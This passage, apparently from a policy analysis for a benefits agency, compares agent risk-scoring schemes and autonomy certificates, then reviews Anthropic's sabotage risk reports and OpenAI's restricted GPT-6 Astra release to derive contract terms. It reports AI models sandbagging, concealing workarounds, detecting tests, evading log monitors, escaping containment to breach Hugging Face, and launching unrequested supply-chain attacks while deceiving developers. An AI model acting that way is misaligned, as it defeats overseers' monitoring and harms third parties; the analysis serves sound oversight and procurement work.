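Liu and colleagues' example of a tool-using agent runs at level 3, with a person able to intervene. It scores 25 points, an average of 2.08. The agent calls outside services through which data could leak, so it scores 3 for both system reach and data egress, which puts it in Tier 3. Their scoring of the payments agent is less convincing. They describe it as executing purchases and payments, but give it 1 for action authority, which their rubric reserves for "read-only or advisory" agents. Full authority to execute transactions scores 3, which would move the agent from Tier 2 to Tier 3. They call these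 scores illustrative and acknowledge that people may score the same agent differently.

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, designed their score for financial institutions. It is

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T,

where I is impact from 1 to 10, A is autonomy from 1 to 5, and T is a tool score, unrelated to the threshold above. Each read-only internal tool adds 0.5 to T, each read-only external tool 1, each tool that makes reversible changes 2.5, and each tool that makes irreversible changes 5, up to a limit of 20. The maximum R is 38. A score of at least 28.5 puts the agent in Tier 1, which here is the *highest* risk. Tier 2 starts at 15.2, and anything lower is Tier 3.

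The limit on T keeps a long list of harmless tools from dominating the score. A read-only indexer with 60 tools scores 9.2, whereas simply adding its unlimited tool score of 30 to its I × A of 2 would give 32. Narayanan and Nagaraj claim to prove that the number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier, but they show only that tools can't do so unless impact and autonomy also add to the score. An agent with impact 7 and autonomy 3 scores 12.6 before tools are counted. Sixteen read-only internal tools add 3.2, which raises the total to 15.8 and moves the agent up a tier. Their own inventory includes a collateral valuation agent with the same impact, autonomy and tool scores.

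### The schemes disagree about the same agent

Under ARC, the tool-using agent is in the highest tier. Narayanan and Nagaraj give an autonomy score of 2 to an agent whose actions a person may interrupt. Even with the maximum impact and tool scores, it would reach only 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 20 = 20, which is in their middle tier. A lower impact score could place it in their lowest tier.

The table below scores three versions of the case-file assistant. All three read claimants' personal files, which presumably count as regulated data and so score 3 on ARC's data sensitivity dimension. For *Recursive Governance*, the table uses an impact of 5 for drafting and 8 for changing payments. Case search is a read-only tool, the document editor makes reversible changes, and the payment system makes irreversible ones.

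| Case-file assistant | Risk tier under ARC | *Recursive Governance* score | Risk tier under *Recursive Governance* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts letters; an officer approves every action | Highest | 4.2 | Lowest |
| Also changes payments; an officer approves every action | Highest | 8.0 | Lowest |
| Changes payments without review | Highest | 27.2 | Middle |

The controls depend on the tier. ARC recommends controls such as third-party validation and continuous monitoring for its highest tier, while an agent in Narayanan and Nagaraj's lowest tier needs only a check of its output distribution before it runs.

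ARC doesn't help the agency choose restrictions here, because removing the payment system leaves the tier unchanged. Liu and colleagues anticipate the objection that their rule is too restrictive, and answer that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one and that early warnings let developers build guardrails. These are fair reasons to examine the assistant closely, but they don't help the agency work out which limits would make it safer.

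*Recursive Governance* separates the versions better but gives too much credit for approval. If a person approves every action, R can't exceed 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, so the agent is always in the lowest tier, even if the approver rarely catches anything. The score is also sensitive to a single judgment, since raising the unreviewed version's impact from 8 to 9 brings its score to 30.2 and puts it in the highest tier.

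No one has checked either score against how agents behave in actual use. Liu and colleagues applied theirs to hypothetical profiles. Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated 17 invented agents with synthetic data and forced one to fail. Their software blocked the six agents that depended on the failed agent and left the other ten running. This shows that the blocking rule works as designed, but not that agents with high scores cause more harm. Testing that would require scoring many real agents and then recording their failures.

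### What a single level leaves out

A contract that says "level 3 at most" means little unless it names the scale. Lassiter and Bent compare several scales. The one by Morris and colleagues describes the AI as a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3, while Feng's uses the same terms for the user and in the reverse order. An agent that works a case alone but needs approval for each payment change is at level 4 of 5 on Feng's scale and at the second of four levels on the OECD's. It is at A2, the third of five levels, in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which doesn't present its levels as universal.

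Autonomy scales can treat the same behaviour in opposite ways. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses a scale by Mirsky on which an agent must recognise its own limits and hand control to a person to reach level 3. On Feng's scale, an agent that hands control to a person can't be at level 5. The "user" in Feng's scale may also be another AI agent, so a level 4 certificate doesn't guarantee human review unless it specifies a human approver.

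Agents at the same autonomy level can also differ in ways the level doesn't show. Two level 4 agents could have the same tools, but one could ask for approval of every payment change and the other only for changes above $500. Feng and colleagues partly address this by tying the certificate to particular tools and a particular environment. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds a separate scale for what an agent can reach and change. It also treats reversibility as a property of the action, since approving a payment doesn't make the money easier to recover.

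Tasks also need separate treatment. *ZGCM-1* (2026) warns that autonomy in a narrow subtask doesn't establish the same autonomy across the whole category of tasks. An agent that can handle changes of address on its own may still be unfit to handle changes of household. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes task-specific certification, with a stricter standard for irreversible or legally significant actions.

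*AI-GRACE* (2026) offers the most practical approach. An organisation writes an "operating envelope" that lists permitted and prohibited actions, required approvals, accounts, data and tools. The autonomy level is only a summary, and the envelope takes precedence. An agency could use a certificate the same way, with the detailed restrictions in the contract and the level as a label. It could also permit less than the certificate allows, because evidence that an agent can work at level 4 doesn't require the agency to permit that level.

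### Changes after certification

An agency can change a prompt or connect a new tool in minutes, and a vendor can replace the model without the agency doing anything. Feng and colleagues rely on the developer to renew the certificate, but don't explain how the certifier would learn of a change. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which outlines a similar licence for agents, acknowledges that its design has no formal protocol for issuing, renewing and revoking certificates, or for what an agent may do during a suspension.

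In some newer designs, software automatically suspends or downgrades an agent. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose comparing a digital fingerprint of the running prompt with the registered one and suspending the agent if they differ. They would also suspend it when the model version changes, until it passes its tests again, but this works only if the vendor discloses the change. In *Soei* (2026), an agent earns a level for one class of task and automatically loses it if a metric crosses its threshold in tests or production, for example after a model upgrade.

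*A2AS* (2025) describes certificates that list an agent's approved behaviours, such as read-only access to certain files. Software enforces the certificate while the agent runs, so it is a stronger way to limit the agent to a list of tools than a document in the agent's metadata. But an organisation may sign its own certificate, so the scheme does not require the independent third-party judgment that Feng and colleagues wanted.

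### Adoption by governments

There is no clear sign that any government has adopted an autonomy certificate, though an agency could be using something similar internally without publishing it. Feng and colleagues mention the UK AI Security Institute only as a possible issuer. Others have used the autonomy levels without the certificate. Liu and colleagues include them in a risk score, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) uses them to classify deployed agents and lists approval requirements, monitoring and emergency stops separately.

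Road vehicles are the nearest legal parallel. In a policy brief on AI agents, the think tank interface cites the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which shifts liability from the occupant to the manufacturer or software developer once a vehicle reaches certain levels of autonomy. An autonomy certificate for an AI agent would not shift liability by itself. To make the certificate bind the vendor, an agency would have to write the autonomy level, the scale it is measured on and the consequences of exceeding that level into the contract.

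## Anthropic's sabotage risk reports

No one issues autonomy certificates yet, so an agency that wants to know whether a model might covertly undermine its work depends largely on the developer's own assessment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published several. In each, it rates how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions, which are roughly actions that its developer and users would not want. One such rating is "very low". The benefits agency can't simply adopt Anthropic's rating, because the rating depends on how Anthropic uses the model. But the assumptions behind it are a good source of contract terms.

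### From a pilot to a routine

The first report in the series, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a practice exercise that assessed models Anthropic had already deployed by summer 2025. According to the full report (Anthropic, 2025), Claude Opus 4 had not crossed the capability threshold at which company policy would call for such an argument about sabotage risk, so no deployment decision depended on the result. By 2026, the risk rating was a regular part of releasing a model.

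| Date | Model | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Low |

The February and April ratings come from separate documents, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview. The argument for Opus 5 is much shorter and appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, which describes the company's tests of it. Anthropic argues there that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose risk it had already rated very low, and shows no new concerning alignment properties. An agency that wants the evidence for Opus 5 therefore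 also has to look at the evidence for Fable 5.

### Which harms count

The Mythos Preview update shows how Anthropic turns test results into a rating. Anthropic considers a powerful organisation that relies heavily on a model, for example to write critical code. The model might tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later disaster more likely. Anthropic is mainly concerned with very large increases in that likelihood, such as 50% or more for a global catastrophe.

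It examines six ways this could happen inside Anthropic. The model could deliberately do poor work across safety research, undermine particular safety projects, plant weaknesses in code, or corrupt the training data of future models. It could also escape the company's control, or keep an unauthorised copy of itself running on the company's computers.

Anthropic leaves honest mistakes and deliberate misuse out of the assessment. The benefits agency's agent gets one payment change in twenty wrong, but these mistakes would not affect the rating however many claimants went unpaid. The assessment would cover the agent's behaviour if it concealed the errors, but even a few hundred hidden payment errors would cause far less harm than Anthropic is trying to rule out.

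The April list also leaves out customer use, because only a small group outside the company had access. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is more relevant to a government buyer. It lists decision sabotage within major governments as one of eight pathways and includes a separate assessment of Claude Gov, a government variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Could the model do it unnoticed?

Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview may be able to carry out every task on the six pathways if nobody monitors it and it can retry after failing. The capability tests therefore mostly measure whether it can avoid detection. In SHADE-Arena, a set of tests with hidden side tasks, Mythos Preview completed the side task undetected about 3.8% of the time when it reasoned at length, while earlier models almost never did. On a private test that Anthropic considers closer to its own work, Mythos Preview did about as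 well as its predecessor.

Anthropic gives the 3.8% without the number of runs, which makes it hard to use. The figure could come from 2 successes in 53 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 13%, or from 38 in 1,000, with an interval of roughly 3% to 5%. An agency that plans to rely on a figure like this should ask the vendor for the number of runs.

The testers also told the model to attempt only side tasks it was confident of completing unnoticed. It attempted just one SHADE-Arena task and succeeded about 35% of the time. The same instruction lowered its success on the private test, so Anthropic suspects that the SHADE-Arena result was a coincidence or that success is easier to predict on SHADE-Arena.

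Anthropic acknowledges that none of these tests reproduces an actual pathway. The secret is written into the model's instructions, which may make it harder to keep than a goal the model acquired in training. Anthropic also can't rule out sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. In a separate evaluation, it found one transcript in which Mythos Preview chose a worse-scoring submission to look less suspicious.

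Mythos Preview's written reasoning is also less trustworthy than Anthropic intended. Because of a technical error, the software that scored the model had access to this reasoning in about 8% of training episodes, which may have taught the model to write reasoning that scores well. Anthropic doesn't know how much this affected the model's reasoning.

If the model attempted sabotage, Anthropic would rely heavily on other Claude models that read its logs afterwards. In the private test, Mythos Preview completed the side task in 69 runs. An early version of the monitor flagged 70% of these, and the current version flagged 93%. But a second filter discards about 95% of the flags before a researcher sees any. Anthropic tested that filter on five transcripts from a staff exercise, and it forwarded four of them. With only five cases, the filter's true success rate could be anywhere from about 28%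 to over 99%.

### Would it try?

Anthropic drew its evidence on propensity from simulated scenarios, records of the model's training, and logs of its own staff's everyday work. It concluded that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model so far but probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk, because staff gave a more capable model harder work and more freedom, so its rare failures could do more damage. The benefits agency could increase its own risk in the same way without noticing, by loosening the autonomy cap whenever the agent improves.

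The most worrying behaviour appeared when something blocked the model's task. It sometimes ignored instructions and took excessive measures to get around the obstacle. In fewer than 0.0002% of its responses, it was also dishonest about these measures or made them harder to notice. All the severe cases involved earlier versions of the model, before Anthropic added training against the behaviour.

That percentage means fewer than two responses per million. If the benefits agency's agent needed 40 responses per case and handled 10,000 cases a month, it would produce 400,000 responses and, at that rate, less than one disguised action a month. But Anthropic could count only what its monitor found, and benefits work may create obstacles that software engineering doesn't, such as a missing tenancy agreement, which might block the agent several times a day.

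An outside partner gave an early version of Mythos Preview an AI research project that already contained small acts of sabotage. The model was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue the sabotage. This result is relevant to an agency that lets one agent finish another agent's cases.

Anthropic has also tested its own auditing by training models to be misaligned and checking whether the audit finds them. In the latest exercise, the model planted bugs in code only under particular conditions of use. The audit missed this, but the log monitor caught it. Anthropic accepts that an audit can miss behaviour that doesn't occur during the audit or in current use, and that such behaviour could emerge when staff start using a new tool.

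### From moderate evidence to "very low"

For any of the six pathways to cause harm, the model must attempt it and succeed, so the risk is

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt).

For each pathway, Anthropic lists reasons why harm is unlikely and grades their strength, but it doesn't put numbers on the two factors. Of the 21 grades in its summary table, eleven are "moderate", ten are "weak" and none is "strong".

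Several moderately strong reasons can together support a very low estimate of risk if they are independent, but Anthropic's are only partly independent. Anthropic cites the finding that Mythos Preview is bad at keeping secrets as evidence both that the audit would have exposed hidden goals and that the monitor would notice a sabotage attempt. If the secrecy tests are misleading, both arguments become weaker.

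In an invented example, there is a 5% chance of an attempt and a 5% chance that it succeeds, so the risk is 0.25%. If there is also a 2% chance that the secrecy tests were badly wrong, in which case both figures are really 50%, the risk becomes 0.98 × 0.25% + 0.02 × 25%, or about 0.75%, three times as high.

A post on the Redwood Research blog examines Anthropic's claim that its assessment would probably have detected a consistently misaligned Mythos Preview. The post treats such assessments as not yet critical, because a model at this level seems unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That may be reasonable for catastrophes, but it doesn't help an agency worried about hidden payment errors, which are much easier to cause.

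Anthropic first deployed Mythos Preview internally before it had worked out the model's risk rating. The model's system card acknowledges that the company did not know how much risk the model posed at that point.

### When the model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would at work, so evaluation awareness could undermine all the propensity tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. So a developer can't assume that a model will stay as unaware as it was early in training.

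Some newer figures are higher. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing but didn't say so in its reasoning. Researchers found this with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model explicitly mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. These results come from different models and tests, so they don't form a single trend. But the 29% figure does show that searching transcripts for remarks about being tested would miss many cases where a model suspects a test.

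How much the benefits agency can infer from its 300 clean trials depends on which of them the agent recognised as tests. Suppose it recognises a random share a of them and always behaves well in those. If it conceals mistakes at rate p when unaware, a trial comes out clean with probability 1 − (1 − a)p, so the upper bound on p is the ordinary bound divided by 1 − a. The bound rises from 1% to 1.4% if a is 29%, and to 10% if a is 90%. If the agent recognises exactly those trials that offer the best chance to conceal something, the clean results give almost no evidence of how it would behave in such cases at work.

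To measure whether awareness of being evaluated changed Mythos Preview's behaviour, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with that awareness and repeated some tests. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse, while deception and power-seeking changed little. This is some reassurance, but Anthropic has no direct evidence that the technique would expose a model that misbehaves only when it believes a situation is real. It also didn't use the technique in its most realistic tests.

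Anthropic mainly addresses this by studying real use, where there is no test for the model to recognise. But everyday work rarely includes the strange or extreme situations in which a hidden tendency might emerge. Anthropic has therefore also made its simulations more realistic by giving the model working tools on isolated computers and, in some cases, copies of the company's own code and real user sessions.

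The UK AI Security Institute has worked on the same problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. UK AISI built software that imitates real deployment, to give the models less reason to suspect a test. Souly and colleagues studied both whether a model tends to distinguish tests from deployment and whether it can. Evaluators need both results because a model might be able to recognise a test but seldom consider whether it is in one.

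The benefits agency could run the agent on real incoming letters for a month and send its payment proposals only to the testers. The agent would see the same material as in live use, although it might still notice that its proposals have no effect.

A model can also mistake real work for a test. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, quotes the company's account of an incident with its Mythos 5 model. During a cybersecurity evaluation, the model recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, but then wrongly convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. The agency should therefore keep its practice database on a separate system with separate accounts, so that protecting the real database does not depend on the agent telling the two apart.

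### Why "very low" became "low"

In a risk report published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In its 1 September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cites that report and attributes its assessment to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, Anthropic also rated the risk from Opus 5.5 as low.

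The earliest of these incidents happened in April and went undetected for about three months, according to the letter from the Office of Rep. Casar. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The Opus 5 system card, which gives the rating of very low, is dated 24 July.

In its April update, Anthropic had already described the weaknesses involved but still rated the risk very low. Its log monitor did not cover most evaluations, and its isolated test environments were sometimes misconfigured in ways that could let a capable model out. The change to "low" therefore seems to be mainly a correction to Anthropic's confidence in its safeguards, rather than a sign that Opus 5.5 did worse in its own tests.

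The ratings are in words, so a buyer can't tell how large the change between them is. But an agency that bought Opus 5 in July based on its system card would have had to follow Anthropic's later publications to learn that the company had become less sure. The agency could ask for a contract term requiring the vendor to promptly report any worse rating, including one for a related model.

### What outside reviewers accepted and disputed

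METR reviewed the pilot report with access to unredacted drafts (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) agreed with the rating but found several of the supporting claims weak. It gave weight instead to the weeks of public use without a major incident.

That evidence now looks weaker than it did in early 2026, because the later incidents went unnoticed for months. The blogger thezvi also argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that capabilities are improving faster than alignment techniques, so the absence of a disaster so far only modestly offsets the rising risk. A brand-new model has no record of public use, so a buyer has to rely on the claims that METR found weak.

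METR also examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 could not automate much of its research. The model had done so well on most of the autonomy evaluations that they no longer showed where its limits were. METR points out that Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. An agency that sets an autonomy cap from a vendor's evaluations should check whether the conclusion comes from tests or from staff opinion.

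For Mythos Preview, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's log monitor and found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. The current monitor can largely withstand about three-quarters of the employee's ordinary strategies, but it caught almost nothing when the employee used the best one. Anthropic replies that the model doesn't know about these weaknesses and gets no feedback that would help it find them, but admits that its defences depend significantly on this secrecy.

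Outside review is not automatic. Anthropic sent METR the Opus 4.6 report and later a revised version, and METR (2026) recommends that readers use its review of the original. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a trust involved in Anthropic's governance had not requested an external review of the August 2026 report, in which the rating got worse. An agency that wants an independent opinion may have to ask for one in the contract.

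### Turning the assumptions into contract terms

Anthropic's rating for Mythos Preview holds only while people use the model roughly as Anthropic does. The benefits agency would use it quite differently.

| What Anthropic assumes | Position at the benefits agency |
|---|---|
| Most risk comes from use inside Anthropic | Officials use the model on claimants' files |
| Automated monitors check most agent work, and researchers follow up | Nobody checks unless the agency or vendor arranges it |
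| Staff know the model's usual mistakes and review important work | New users may approve hundreds of changes a day |
| The model can't manage access controls | The answer depends on the agent's account |
| Use stays similar to the use Anthropic has observed | The agency adds letters, databases and tools of its own |

The agency can't borrow the rating, but it can turn each assumption into a requirement. For monitoring, the contract could provide:

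*The agent may change payment records only while an automated monitor checks at least 95% of its sessions. A trained official must examine every serious alert within two working days. If coverage falls below 95% in any week, the agent may only propose changes until the agency confirms that coverage has recovered.*

The agency would have to choose the 95% itself. It should first test the monitor on benefits cases with planted concealment, because Anthropic's detection rates come largely from software work and are little guide to whether a monitor would notice a misleading summary of a tenancy agreement. If the vendor hosts the agent, the contract must also require the vendor to supply complete logs. Since an official may read an alert two days late, the agency should restrict the agent to payments that it can stop or recover within that time.

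The assumption about similar use could become a second term:

*Neither party may change the model version, the agent's tools, its stored memory or the software that runs it without 30 days' written notice. After any such change, the agent may not alter payment records until it has passed the agency's sabotage trials again.*

This term binds both parties because either can change the conditions of use. The audit's failure to catch the bug-planting model is a good reason for the term to cover tools and memory as well as the model. Repeating all 300 trials after every small change would be expensive, so the parties might agree on fewer trials for minor updates.

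Even with both terms in force, the agency would still need its own judgment about payment errors and their concealment, because Anthropic's rating did not cover harms of that size. Before signing, the agency should also ask whether Anthropic has assessed government use of the specific model it is being offered. An assessment of Claude Gov from February would not show that Anthropic had assessed a model released in September.

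## The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

Buyers have to work out for themselves which limits should follow from Anthropic's ratings. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, set limits when it released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It blocked some of the model's hacking abilities for ordinary customers but let organisations it had approved use them. Later that month it decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, at all. A benefits agency that buys Astra for its case work gets OpenAI's limits automatically, so it needs to know which of its own risks those limits cover.

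### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, to evaluate dangerous capabilities and decide which safeguards a model needs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework's High and Critical levels for cybersecurity both refer to zero-day exploits, which are working attacks that use flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. OpenAI defined High when it began planning for models that strong, and restated the definition of Critical in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

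| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Develop remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, *or* give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites | Develop zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, *or* devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal |
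| When OpenAI needs safeguards | Before deployment | During development as well as before deployment |
| First model treated as reaching it | February 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

A model rated Critical needs safeguards earlier because it could do damage while OpenAI is still training and testing it, even if no customer has access.

OpenAI assigns the High and Critical levels according to a model's capability, regardless of how reliably it follows rules, so a weak model that often ignored its instructions would be rated below High. OpenAI also wrote the framework and decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough.

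### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested internally how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol but not Astra, could attack computer systems. The agents escaped containment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, according to The National's *OpenAI unveils 'world's most intelligent model' Astra with cyber security in focus* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports that roughly 700 agents took part, and that they communicated with each other and tried to conceal what they were doing.

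Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and OpenAI later confirmed that agents from its own evaluation were responsible, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). A gap in monitoring may partly explain why OpenAI didn't stop them. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and its largest training runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools.

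After further tests, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident (*Path to Astra*, 2026). If so, OpenAI had safeguards that could have stopped the agents but wasn't using them where it tested the agents' hacking. The benefits agency could make the same mistake by testing its agent on a practice system with fewer controls than the live one.

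In response, OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or reach the internet through tools. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. It then strengthened the isolation of individual workloads and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. Under the new network controls, one compromised workload or service should not be enough to open a route to the internet.

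The new monitoring starts with classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (unit of text) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which read the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

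Even if everything goes to plan, that could leave an agent running for an hour. An agent that commits one payment change a minute would make 60 in that time. The benefits agency would do better to delay each payment until the monitor has had time to work.

UK AISI had a similar failure in one of its own tests that summer. It told the agents which simulated networks they could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but gave them live internet access so that they could download tools, according to OpenAI. It also switched off the cyber classifiers, the software that normally blocks hacking. UK AISI found 19 incidents, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. These agents did not have to break out to reach the internet, and their instructions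 were the only restriction on what they could attack.

OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems and had resumed by mid-November, after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It based this conclusion on a few days of internal evaluations and expert opinion. Although testing was still under way, the company tightened its controls at once. It required Astra's test environments to be isolated, with restricted networks and tools, and paused internal work with the model that didn't yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

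An agency could write the same order of events into a contract, so that a restriction applies until tests have ruled the risk out. The benefits agency's 300 clean trials can't rule out that the agent conceals mistakes in 1% of cases. If the agency had decided beforehand that 1% was too much, it would keep the agent from handling payments until further trials ruled out a rate that high.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical level on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August, after the model's knowledge cut-off in April. Astra again did much better than Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened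 operating system, and it found ways through the defences of both.

A model can be designated Critical without being able to break into every system. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, found that Astra did much better than Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither model solved any in the top category. The definition of Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems without giving a number, so the designation depends partly on judgment.

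### Who got which capabilities

OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September. It planned to extend access over the following days to paying ChatGPT users and to developers who connect through its API, the interface that lets other software use the model. Access to Astra's hacking abilities depends on who the user is.

| User | Cyber work available |
|---|---|
| Account that OpenAI considers higher risk | Less than for other users; the model refuses a broader range of requests |
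| General user | Defensive tasks such as secure code review; the model refuses to write a working demonstration of an attack |
| Approved member of Daybreak, OpenAI's cyber defence programme | Authorised vulnerability research and security testing |
| Alpha tester, one of a small group of partners | The most advanced capabilities |

*OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*, in The Indian Express, reports the refusals for general users, and Fortune (2026) reports the limit to a handful of partners. As of 1 September, OpenAI planned to start with the alpha testers and widen access through a tier called Daybreak Blue. Organisations apply to join Daybreak, and OpenAI requires additional vetting for wider access. In November it added GPT‑6 Cyber, a separate model trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope researchers set.

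The government could give input on the release but apparently could not block it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that Astra had gone through the White House's voluntary review and that officials had requested no changes to the safety measures.

Most of these limits depend on the model refusing and on classifiers catching requests it doesn't refuse. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around the rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Astra failed to refuse about one in twelve, which other safeguards would have had to stop. Vetting also helps only if an organisation limits access to the people OpenAI thought it was approving.

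The benefits agency doesn't need any of the advanced capabilities, so it should ask for the general version and a contract that bars upgrades without the agency's consent. It would still have to plan for false alarms. OpenAI runs another monitor on all of Astra's work with tools to catch unauthorised actions by the model itself, and warns that its checks may stop legitimate tasks, including long-running ones unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, a user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but through the API the task stops.

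An agency that connects the agent to its case system would probably use the API. The monitor might then stop a case after the agent has changed the payment but before it has written to the claimant. The contract should require the vendor to report each stop promptly, and the agency needs someone to finish the case by hand. OpenAI also intends to keep adjusting these safeguards, so the limits may change after signing unless the contract prevents it.

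### UK AISI's simulated attacks

On 28 September, UK AISI published a test of whether Astra kept to its assignment, which is more directly relevant to the agency's problem. The institute had tested a pre-release version in a simulation, with no live systems and the cyber classifiers off. Testers gave the model a security test to carry out, with some software outside its scope. They counted how often it went on to complete a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on.

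Astra carried out these attacks in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Nobody had asked for them. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

The percentages alone don't show how precise the comparison is. If the testers ran each model the same number of times, the smallest number of runs per model that fits both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. With 48 runs each, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 17% to 44% for Astra and 1% to 17% for Sol. These intervals are wide, but two models equally inclined to attack would still be unlikely to differ this much by chance.

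UK AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. Vague wording may explain part of the 29.2%, but it can't explain the attacks that continued under the clearer instructions.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the other two models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. At the benefits agency, a request for approval should therefore block the action until a named officer decides. A contract could also state that silence, an automatic reply or a general instruction to use judgment never counts as approval.

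These results are good evidence against relying on a task limit that exists only in the prompt, such as an instruction to leave fraud files alone. Blocking the agent's account from opening those files is safer, but this model is so good at finding security flaws that the block has to withstand an attack as well as an ordinary mistake.

UK AISI measured the 29.2% on an earlier version with the classifiers off, so it is not an estimate of how often the public version attacks anyone. OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour, but the test couldn't measure how often the classifiers would have succeeded. The institute says the main limitation is that the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs that it was in a simulation. It still considers it possible that Astra could attempt such attacks outside a simulation. In the same month, Australia's prime minister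 confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal.

A cyber test is also weak evidence of how often an agent would exceed its authority while handling benefits letters. The agent could do so much less often in that work, because it would have less reason to. But classifiers designed to detect hacking might miss an agent using a valid account to read the wrong claimant's file.

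OpenAI's own tests had supported the opposite conclusion. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident and added traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Sol, without production safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of tests, while Astra attempted none. Astra also never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had refused one of its actions.

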